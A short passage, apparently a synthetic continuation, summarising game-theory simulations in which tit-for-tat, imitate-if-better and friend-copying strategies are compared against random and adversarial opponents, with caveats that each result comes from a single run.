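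When both opponents chose at random, tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better did at least as well as the friend, though neither is guaranteed to in this game. Imitate-if-better finished ahead because once it copied the action that always earns 1, it kept that action, while the friend went on experimenting. The results were almost the same when the player's opponent always chose whatever hurt the player most.

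Each result comes from a single run, so the simulations show what can happen but not how often. Plain imitators lose when the friend they copy stays with an action that works only against the friend's own opponent. The results were good in the larger simulation because the friend learned to use the one action that works against every opponent, and that action was just as good for the player who copied it.
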